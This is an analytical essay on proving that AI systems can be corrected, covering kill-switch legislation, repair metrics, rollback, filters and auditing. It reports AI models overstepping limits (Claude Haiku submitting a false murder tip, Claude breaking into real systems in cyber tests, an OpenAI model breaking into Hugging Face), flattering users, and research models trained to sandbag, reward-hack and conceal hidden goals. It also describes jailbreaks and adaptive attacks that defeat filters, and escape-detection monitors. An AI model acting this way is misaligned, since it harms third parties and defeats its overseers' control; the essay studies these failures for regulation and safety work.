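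The sponsors describe a wider power in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), where Lieu's office writes that the department could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The announcement presents the bill as a response to the problems with Fable 5 and the Hugging Face break-in.

The power to issue orders probably would not have covered Fable 5. The model had not killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and the people who got past its safeguards were researchers testing it. The Hugging Face case is harder to judge because it looks like a loss of control but began in an internal evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for structured testing applied, and the department could answer that a test is no longer structured once the model leaves the test environment.

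A law requiring this capability would be broader than a power to issue orders, because a company would have to maintain the capability whether or not an incident had occurred. Under such a law, Anthropic might have needed to have a way to suspend groups of users ready before June 2026, but it still might not have been able to tell which users were foreign nationals.

A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage data, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had acted. The department would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The proposal would create a statutory process, which Anthropic asked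 for after the Fable 5 order.

A company could face US penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required capability and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The EU fine is capped at 3% of annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. At its maximum, the US penalty for defying an order would reach that amount after 15 days. Because the US penalty grows each day, it gives a company more reason to act quickly.

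The bill does not require companies to test shutting down a model before they release it. The department could investigate and demand documents at any time, but it would have to check that a shutdown had worked only if it had ordered the shutdown. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

The bill addresses open-weight models only indirectly, by requiring the department to consider how developers make their weights available when it revises its definitions. Until then, the bill would cover companies that offer a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A developer that only posted weights for download might not be covered, and the company that ran the downloaded model for paying customers might be covered instead. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

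### China's duty to retrain

In 2021, a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued non-binding ethical guidelines for AI. They state that people have the right to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, binding since August 2023, require a company that discovers its service producing illegal content to stop the output, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The authorities can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Illegal content includes both incitement to terrorism and political speech that the government forbids.

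Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not require companies to show beforehand that retraining would work. A draft from April 2023 would have given them three months to retrain a model to stop producing the offending content. The final version kept the duty to retrain but dropped the deadline.

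## Deciding what would count as proof

China's Interim Measures oblige a company to retrain a model that produces illegal content, but set no standard for how well the retraining must work. A rule that required proof of correctability would need such a standard, or inspectors would have nothing to check. They could ask for six measurements:

- Time to detect: how long the harmful behaviour goes on before the developer knows about it.
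- Time to correct: how long the developer then takes to stop it, by whatever means.
- Residual failure rate: the share of cases in which the behaviour still occurs after the correction.
- Success on variants: how well the correction works on versions of the fault that the developer did not use in making it, such as the same request in another language.
- Regressions: what worked before the correction and works worse after it.
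- Duration: how long the correction keeps working while attackers adapt and the developer ships new versions.

Anthropic published a residual failure rate after the Fable 5 repair, and Mercor measured some of the regressions. Neither company published figures for variants or duration, and readers have to piece together the two times from letters and news reports.

### How delay and failure add up

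A simple formula shows how some of these measurements combine. It is only an illustration:

harmful events = r(Td + Tc) + r·e·Tr

Here r is the number of harmful events per day, Td and Tc are the days the developer takes to detect and to correct the fault, e is the residual failure rate, and Tr is the number of days the model stays in service afterwards.

Suppose a fault causes 10 harmful events a day, and the developer needs 60 days to notice it and another 14 to correct it. By then, 740 events will have occurred. Cutting the correction time to one day would reduce the total to 610, while halving the detection time instead would reduce it to 440. If the correction failed to prevent 1% of the events, 30 more would occur over the remaining 300 days in service.

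With these numbers, better monitoring prevents more harm than a near-instant repair, and eliminating the last 1% of failures prevents little. Other numbers would change this ranking. At a residual failure rate of 25%, 750 events would follow the correction, more than came before it.

The residual rate also has to include attempts that use variants of the original technique. Suppose the repair stops 99% of attempts with the original technique, but half of all attempts now use new variants, of which it stops only 60%. The overall failure rate is then 20.5%, which results in 615 events instead of 30. If the failure rate stayed at 1% for 100 days and the repair then stopped working altogether, there would be about 2,000 events.

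Tc ends when the harm stops, even if the repair is unfinished. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours of the government's order, so Tc was short, but the repaired model took more than two weeks to return. A regulator would want to know both Tc and the time until the repaired model returns, because users have no service between the shutdown and the return.

The formula simplifies real faults. If a jailbreak spreads through online forums, r rises during the delay, and the last day of waiting does more harm than the first. Some events are also far worse than others. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator would care about the chance of even one success, and a daily average would be of little use.

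### Seventy-two days to find a false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. On the night of 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description in the area. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had instructions never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but that they "did not rule out form submissions".

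The police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about it until then and called the delay "unacceptable".

Correcting the problem seems to have been much easier than finding it. Anthropic shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. By 9 October it had also turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing. It said publicly that it was also changing its training, a slower fix whose success is harder to check.

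Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other incidents that "had minimal real-world impact". But the company was running the test itself and still took ten weeks to notice. A fault in public use might be noticed sooner, because users complain, or later, because the developer has to find it among millions of ordinary conversations. Fable 5's traffic is kept for only 30 days, so if such a fault went unnoticed for 72 days, the records of how it began might already be gone.

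In another case the delay was longer. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

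Monitoring can also work in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so detection and a first correction of such behaviour take almost no time. It would probably have missed the false tip, though, because Haiku was supposed to be on the web.

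A regulator could measure detection directly by having testers with ordinary customer accounts start misusing a model in an agreed way, without telling the monitoring team, and timing how long the developer took to notice. This test would be harder to arrange for a fault like the false tip, where nobody was trying to make the model misbehave.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer repairs a fault, tries 299 times to trigger it, and never succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 299 trials would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

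Stronger claims need many more trials. The number required is roughly three divided by the claimed failure rate, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. Running 30,000 trials takes little work if a program can recognise a failure, but a lot if a weapons expert has to read each answer and judge whether it would help an attacker.

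Whether a 0.01% success rate is low enough depends on how often people try. At a million attempts a day, 100 would still succeed.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester rewords one prompt 299 times, the trials may succeed or fail together, and could provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials. More trials of the same kind would not help if the model detected that it was being tested.

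Attackers deliberately break the assumption that requests are picked at random from a fixed collection. They look for requests that work, then reuse and share them. A filter that stops 99.99% of a tester's prompts may stop none of the prompts an attacker sends next week.

For misuse, a regulator needs to know both the failure rate and how long a skilled team takes to break the repaired model, and with what access. The second measurement is also imperfect, since Amazon found its jailbreak of Fable 5 within days despite long outside testing before launch. But if a team of five tries for three weeks and fails, the regulator learns something about attackers that it could not learn from 30,000 automated prompts.

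### Checking that a repair breaks nothing else

A developer can usually lower the residual failure rate by blocking more requests. Fable 5's filters have what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", mostly harmless requests that they block in case some are dangerous. Widening the margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. If a regulator measured only residual failures, a developer could pass most easily by making the model less useful, so the regulator also has to measure regressions on the same version of the model.

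*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a way to certify that an update has not made a model worse by more than a set amount. Its method, DISCERN, runs the old and new versions on the same incoming requests. Where both give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the requests on which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of requests, the new version cannot be more than 0.5 percentage points less accurate. A developer that had promised to lose no more than one percentage point of accuracy could then certify the update without having anyone check the answers.

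If the versions disagree more often, people check only a sample of the disagreements. When the versions disagree on 5% of requests, this takes about a twentieth of the checking that sampling all requests would. Balachandran also uses a method whose guarantee holds however often the developer looks at the results and whenever it stops. In an ordinary statistical test, a developer that looks every day and stops as soon as the results look good will reach a false conclusion more often than the stated error rate allows.

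He tested it on 785 pairs of old and new models, replaying more than 14,000 streams of requests. It raised no false alarms and certified 56% of the harmless updates with no human checking. Where checking was needed, people had to check a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 for uniform sampling.

The language models in those tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they sorted text into categories. The guarantee does not extend to open-ended answers that a person or another model must judge. A chatbot's old and new versions will word almost every reply differently, so they would disagree nearly all the time even if neither was worse.

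It might suit safety filters better, because a filter's output is just "allow" or "block". To estimate how many more harmless requests Fable 5's new filter would block, Anthropic could have run the old and new filters on the same traffic and had people check only the requests that the two filters treated differently. The choice of traffic would matter, because an average over all requests might have hidden the fall in debugging that Mercor found. DISCERN can give separate verdicts for different kinds of request, but someone has to choose the kinds beforehand.

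Some regressions do not show up as lower accuracy. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that people learn when to trust an AI system, and that an update can make this knowledge out of date without their noticing. For example, a doctor may know that a diagnostic tool is unreliable on one kind of scan. If a repair moves the weakness to another kind, the doctor may be more likely to be misled even if the tool is as accurate overall as before. Ferrario and Hatherley reject announcing every change because users would get too many notices. They propose telling users when a change passes a threshold that matters for their work. A regulator could treat such a notice as part of the correction.

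### Records, drills and planted faults

A developer could offer three forms of proof that it can produce good figures when a real fault turns up.

| Form of proof | What the developer shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | How quickly and how well it corrected earlier faults | Includes only faults that somebody found |
| Announced drill | That it can carry out a planned withdrawal or repair | Staff know what is coming and can prepare for it |
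| Seeded-fault test | That a team can find and repair a fault it knows nothing about | Planted faults may be easier than natural ones |

A developer's past record is easy to collect, and hard to fake if the incidents were public. But new developers do not have one, and a short list of faults can mean that the model is good or that nobody looked hard for them.

Announced drills are good at exposing practical problems. If Anthropic had rehearsed a partial withdrawal before June 2026, it would have discovered that it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Drills are a much weaker test of whether a developer can diagnose a fault, because everyone involved already knows what the fault is.

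In a seeded-fault test, one team plants a fault in a model and another team, which does not know what the fault is, has to find and repair it. Researchers have mostly tried the finding part. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers) and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin, because three successes in four attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

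*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the contest more adversarial. Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. A red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged, and chose the tasks to defeat the investigators. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee judged the result. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that scored at least four out of seven for clarity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatting with the models from outside was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

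Those winning conditions would suit a regulator. A team cannot pass by calling every model faulty, because some in the set are not, or by making a lucky guess, because a referee has to follow the evidence.

Human contests are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Further training made the models less likely to confess when asked. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess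 was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58% by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Some other tools made the agent less successful. One, a steering method meant to make the models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have. The agent investigated those faults, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

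Finding evidence of a fault was also easier than understanding it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent often mistook this for flattery, even though it had summaries that described exactly this behavior. A repair team that made the same mistake would train the model to flatter less and leave the real fault in place.

### A test of repair

The contests run by Marks, Taylor and Sheshadri ended when the investigators named the fault. A test of correctability would also have to cover the repair. An independent body could take copies of the model a developer wants to release, leave a few clean, and plant a different fault in each of the others. The repair team would get only what it would have in a real incident, such as a batch of complaints or suspicious traffic. Once the team declared a copy repaired, outside testers would try variants of the fault it had never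 seen, check for regressions, and train the copy further to see whether the fault came back.

The faults could come from real incidents and experiments. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog, for example, describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

The independent body would need access to the weights and enough computing power to train them, which is more than most evaluators get now. The EU's July 2026 regulation lets the Commission ask for weights, but only during an evaluation of a model it already supervises. Because the independent body would also be making harmful versions of a very capable model, it would have to guard them at least as well as the developer guards the original.

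The sampling limit applies here too, and is harder to overcome because each trial requires a full investigation. If a developer found and repaired all 14 planted faults in a test, this result would support a success rate above about 81% at 95% confidence. To support a success rate above 95% at the same confidence, the developer would have to find and repair 59 out of 59.

### From known faults to unknown ones

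Even a perfect score would show only that the developer can correct faults like the ones in the test. A known fault usually comes with examples, as the Amazon jailbreak did, and the developer can use them to make and check the repair. A developer whose model was quietly giving worse advice to one group of customers might have no such examples.

A record of successful repairs also consists mostly of easier cases. People find the faults that are easy to find, and those are probably easier to repair too, because whoever can recognise a behaviour can usually test for it and train against it.

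The AuditBench results show that success on one kind of fault can be a poor predictor of success on another. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Some models learned from documents that described the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The models were also trained not to confess, some more strongly than others. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. With the tool that did best overall, it found the fault in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

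An auditor who had practised only on the easy models would have been far too confident about the hard ones, even though both had the same behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted fault best resembles what future models will do. They add that all their planted faults may be unrealistically easy to find, because such narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model.

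Collingridge thought people could judge how flexible a system is without knowing what will go wrong with it. He was probably right about the organisational part of correctability. A developer that can switch off a model, reach its customers and ship a new filter within a day can do so whatever the fault is, and a record or a drill is decent evidence of that. His view is much less convincing for finding a hidden behaviour and training it away, because success then depends heavily on what the fault is and how it got there. A regulator could reasonably accept a record or a drill as proof of speed, but ask for seeded-fault tests with several kinds of fault before believing a claim about repair.

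### Deadlines that depend on severity

A regulator that set the same deadline for every correction would be too strict about small faults or too lenient about serious ones. For one class of fault, Anthropic has published a draft severity scale that it was developing with other companies when Fable 5 returned. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

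The score has four parts. Capability gain is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero and the scoring stops.

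Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The draft sets no deadlines, but a regulator could add them. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last and the regulator allows 60 days for level 1. To keep expected harm about equal across levels, it would allow 12 days for level 2, a little over two days for level 3 and about half a day for level 4.

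The regulator would also have to decide when the time allowed for a fix begins. Anthropic has promised preliminary fixes for the worst jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity, so a long argument about severity could delay the fix. The regulator could avoid that by counting from the day the report arrives and using a provisional severity score. It might then have to shorten the deadline if the technique leaked, because the score depends partly on discoverability, which is zero for a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret and the maximum for one that is already public.

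The scale alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic would have rated the capability gain close to zero, and officials near the top. But a neutral laboratory could have tested those ratings by giving the same tasks to other available models.

The scale also covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It can't be used to rate a false police tip, a model that flatters its users or one that hides its own mistakes. Regulators would need other scales for those, and it is hard to see what "capability gain" would mean for a fault that no attacker is exploiting.

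One reason Anthropic suggests for raising a jailbreak's level is that it exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. If higher levels carry shorter deadlines, the faults that take longest to repair could get the least time, too little for any developer to finish the repair. For the top levels, the regulator would have to require developers to stop the harm within hours, by switching the model off or restricting who can use it, and set a separate, longer deadline for the repair.

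## Testing withdrawal, rollback and safety filters

A developer that has to stop a dangerous fault within hours has no time to retrain the model, but it can restrict access, return to an earlier version, rewrite the model's instructions or add a safety filter. These corrections do not change the model's weights, so they are quick to make and fairly easy to reverse. However, they leave the faulty behaviour in the model and work only on hosted models.

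### Five ways to restrict access

O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early list of these options in 2023. They sorted them into five kinds.

| Restriction | Examples | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block an account, or serve only an approved list | A few known people are misusing the model |
| On frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users | The harm grows with volume, as with mass disinformation |
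| On capabilities | Filter answers, or stop customers training their own variants | Dangerous answers have a recognisable form, such as a viral genome |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing | The harm arises in one setting |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, or cut the power | Even proper use by an approved customer is dangerous |

A developer can combine withdrawal and rollback. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer keep the model running only for customers whose safety depended on it. Everyone else would get the previous-generation model until the developer fixed the problem.

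The narrower restrictions can fail. In another of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the service running only for approved customers, but the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

"Deployment Corrections" divides the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Much of the work comes in preparation, when the developer sets triggers, decides who may act, trains its staff and writes contracts that allow it to interrupt service. The authority to act could be shared, as in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. When monitoring reveals a real incident, the developer informs the authorities, applies the restriction and moves customers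 to a backup. Afterwards it looks for the cause, tests the repair and restores the service.

### What developers promise now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies. Nine of them set out conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, typically when dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Promising to hold back a new model doesn't commit a company to withdrawing one that millions of people already use.

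OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's plan for responding to incidents after release, which includes teams to investigate and contain them and a commitment to address their root causes. It sets no deadline for containing an incident or repairing the model. OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document in August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

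In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its earlier ones, and to report changes. It recommends that all leading developers either restrict what their models will do or detect and act on misuse quickly, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. The first version of the policy was stricter in one respect, since it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

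These documents show a regulator that a company has a plan, but they are poor evidence that the plan works, because none of these commitments includes a measured time or success rate.

### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Companies readily withdraw new AI features. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Google dropped a feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta dropped an Instagram photo tool after a week. By contrast, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for over a year when OpenAI tried to remove it.

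On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's personality. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By OpenAI's own count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it was free to reverse the decision when users protested. A developer withdrawing a dangerous model would face the same protests and have to resist them. Pressure could also come from people with more to lose. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths, and that customers, shareholders and perhaps even regulators will push harder against restrictions as dependence grows.

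Their remedy is to agree on a fallback with each safety-critical customer beforehand. A hospital might switch to an earlier model, to ordinary software or to its own staff. They add that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

A developer should prove that it can withdraw a model by showing the regulator the logs of a recent drill. The logs should show how long it took from the decision to withdraw the model until the last copy stopped responding, including copies on other companies' clouds. The drill should include a partial withdrawal, which Anthropic could not carry out in June 2026. The regulator should also ask whether safety-critical customers have tried working without the model, since a fallback that exists only in a contract may fail when it is needed.

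### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

OpenAI published unusually exact times for its rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

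OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem. It then changed the instructions within hours, which it says removed much of the harm during the rollback, which it spread over a day to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed many of them to the problem.

OpenAI could have caught the fault earlier. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. None of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI has since added tests for it and promised to block releases over similar problems.

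The missing test also weakens the evidence that the rollback worked. OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced answers, but did not publish a flattery score for either version. The claim is plausible because people had already used the earlier version and knew how it behaved. If the fault had been subtler, someone would have had to run the same test on both versions to tell whether the rollback had worked.

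### How a rollback works

To roll back a model, a developer must have kept the old weights and the instructions, filters and tool settings used with them, since an old model may behave differently under new instructions. It also needs enough computers set up to run the old version for all users. Before rolling back, it has to check which fixes would be lost. If the March version of a model fixed a jailbreak and the April version introduced flattery, returning to the February version would remove the flattery but bring back the jailbreak.

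The developer then routes users' requests to the old version. Doing this in stages lets engineers stop if something breaks, though the faulty version keeps answering some people in the meantime. If the fault is dangerous enough, the developer should switch off the faulty version before starting the old one.

When a developer replaces a faulty version of a model, the change does not reach everyone. Cloud companies that resell the model may run their own copies and have to make the change themselves. Many business customers also choose a fixed version so that their products do not change without warning. Those who chose the faulty version would keep it until the developer disabled it or persuaded them to move, and either step may break their products.

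AI agents add another problem, because they store information between tasks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the parts that determine how an agent behaves: the model, its prompts, its memory, its tools, the software that coordinates them and the limits placed on it. Restoring the model alone leaves the other parts unchanged.

Suppose a faulty model runs a company's purchasing agent from Monday to Thursday and wrongly notes that a supplier has passed its safety checks. After the rollback, the restored model reads the note and places an order. The developer could reset the agent's memory to Sunday night, but that would also erase four days of correct notes. If the agent had labelled every note with the version that wrote it, someone could review just the faulty model's notes.

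Last, the developer has to check the result. One method, called shadow deployment, is to run the restored version on live requests without letting its answers take effect, and compare those answers with the faulty version's.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not reverse what the faulty version has already done outside the developer's systems. Lonkar makes this point about agents, which may have sent emails, paid invoices or deleted files. Chatbots have the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone who learned from a chatbot how to exploit a security flaw still has that information after the rollback.

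The developer can still limit the damage by telling the people affected, as Anthropic eventually told the Philadelphia police about the false tip. To do that, the developer needs a record of every outside action the faulty version took, kept for longer than the fault is likely to go unnoticed.

### How often rollbacks succeed

Developers of large language models do not routinely publish how often their rollbacks succeed. One of the few measurements comes from robotics. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a system that manages updates to a simulated robot arm's skills, such as grasping and placing objects. They disturbed the arm after an update, for instance with noisy sensors or delayed movements, and recorded whether a rollback returned it to a safe, working state.

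Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of cases over five runs of 48 attempts each. The rate varied little between types of disturbance, ranging from 78.3% to 81.7%. About one rollback in five failed, even though the system was designed with rollback in mind.

An update can also damage the means of reversing it. In one example from Qin and colleagues, a new version of the grasping skill succeeds more often but drops an alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. Their system screens updates for this problem before accepting them. They calculated that the success rate would fall to 58.3% without this screening and to 52.1% without monitoring after the update. These two figures are less certain than the 79.6% because they come mainly from calculations on recorded data.

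Their results also support testing updates in shadow deployment. Of the problems their tests detected in updates, 40% appeared only in shadow deployment, after isolated tests had missed them.

The 79.6% figure is a poor guide to chatbots because it comes from one simulated robot with a few skills. A chatbot has no arm to return to a safe position, which should make rollback easier, but it may have thousands of business customers on different versions. The figure may be too high even for real robots, because a simulator can put everything back instantly, while a real arm might be holding something heavy.

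A regulator could get a better estimate of the rollback success rate by having the developer run repeated drills. Rollbacks on a test copy of the service are easy to repeat, so it is feasible to get the 59 successes in a row needed to support a 95% success rate, provided the drills vary the version, the customers and the load. The developer should also show that it can list every customer still on a given version, restore an agent's memory to a chosen date, and trace the actions a version took outside the service.

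### Grok and the limits of quick fixes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to correct its chatbot Grok in public several times. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the software and instructions around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. It stopped Grok from posting text replies, removed the instructions and apologised on 12 July. According to xAI, the underlying model was not the cause, so there was no need to retrain it.

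But the posts had already spread. When people asked a newer version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "Hitler". The first correction had removed the original cause, but the material online had created a new one, so xAI had to change the instructions again.

In January 2026, people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not change what it would produce. On 14 January the company said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

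Reuters then tested the correction. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. Meanwhile, Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images than before.

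xAI seems to have corrected one route to the model and left another largely open. A developer can easily make this mistake with instructions and filters, because each product built on a model may have its own. Before accepting such a correction, a regulator should ask for a list of every route by which people can reach the model, and for outside test results on each. It should ask for the tests again after a few weeks, since a later change to the instructions could undo the repair without anyone noticing.

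### Refining Fable 5's biology filter

A safety filter like Fable 5's is a small AI model that learns from examples what to block and allow. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The company judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that refining the filter before launch would delay the release by weeks or months.

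The company narrowed the filter on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the filter and checked it. They did not change the weights of Fable 5.

Afterwards, patients could ask about lab results and students about coursework. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which excludes much professional research. Work in these fields can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

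Harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Blocking only 0.1% of harmless requests would let about 9,000 more of them through, but if this also lowered the catch rate to 90%, nine more dangerous requests would get through.

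Anthropic reported the benefit to users, an 85% fall in biology requests passed to a weaker model, but not how many harmful or dual-use requests the filter missed before or after the change. It said only that it had verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on such requests. Because Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, it may be better both at allowing harmless requests and at catching harmful ones, but it may also miss slightly more harmful ones. A regulator should ask how often the old and new filters flag harmless requests and how often they miss harmful ones, with both tested on the same set of requests, including some from people trying to disguise what they want.

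A developer under no pressure might leave a crude emergency filter in place for months, so a regulator that accepts one should also set a deadline for narrowing it.

### Patching from a few examples

When a new jailbreak appears, a developer may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough to defend against it. They had a language model write many variations on each known jailbreak, then used these to update the defences. Of the five methods they tried, retraining a filter that checks users' requests worked best.

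With one example of each type of jailbreak, this filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type more than 240-fold, and that of modified versions more than 15-fold. If a modified attack had worked half the time before, a 15-fold cut would leave it working about 3% of the time. The results depended on how many variations the language model wrote and how good they were.

These results are impressive for so little evidence, and they suggest a developer could patch a reported jailbreak quickly if it had the tools ready. But the modified attacks came from a fixed collection. Real attackers would see that their requests were failing and try something else.

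In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, using attacks adapted to each defence. Several of the defences were filters. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Quick patches still stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet, and each one forces a skilled attacker to do more work. How much they help depends on whether the developer can patch faster than attackers adapt. A regulator could test that by giving a developer one example of a new jailbreak, timing the patch, and then paying a skilled team to break it. The developer would patch again each time the team succeeded, and the regulator would record how long each side took. If the attackers needed an hour each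 time and the developer needed a day, attackers could get past the filter most of the time, and the developer would have to restrict access while it worked on a patch.

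## Testing whether harmful behaviour can be trained or steered away

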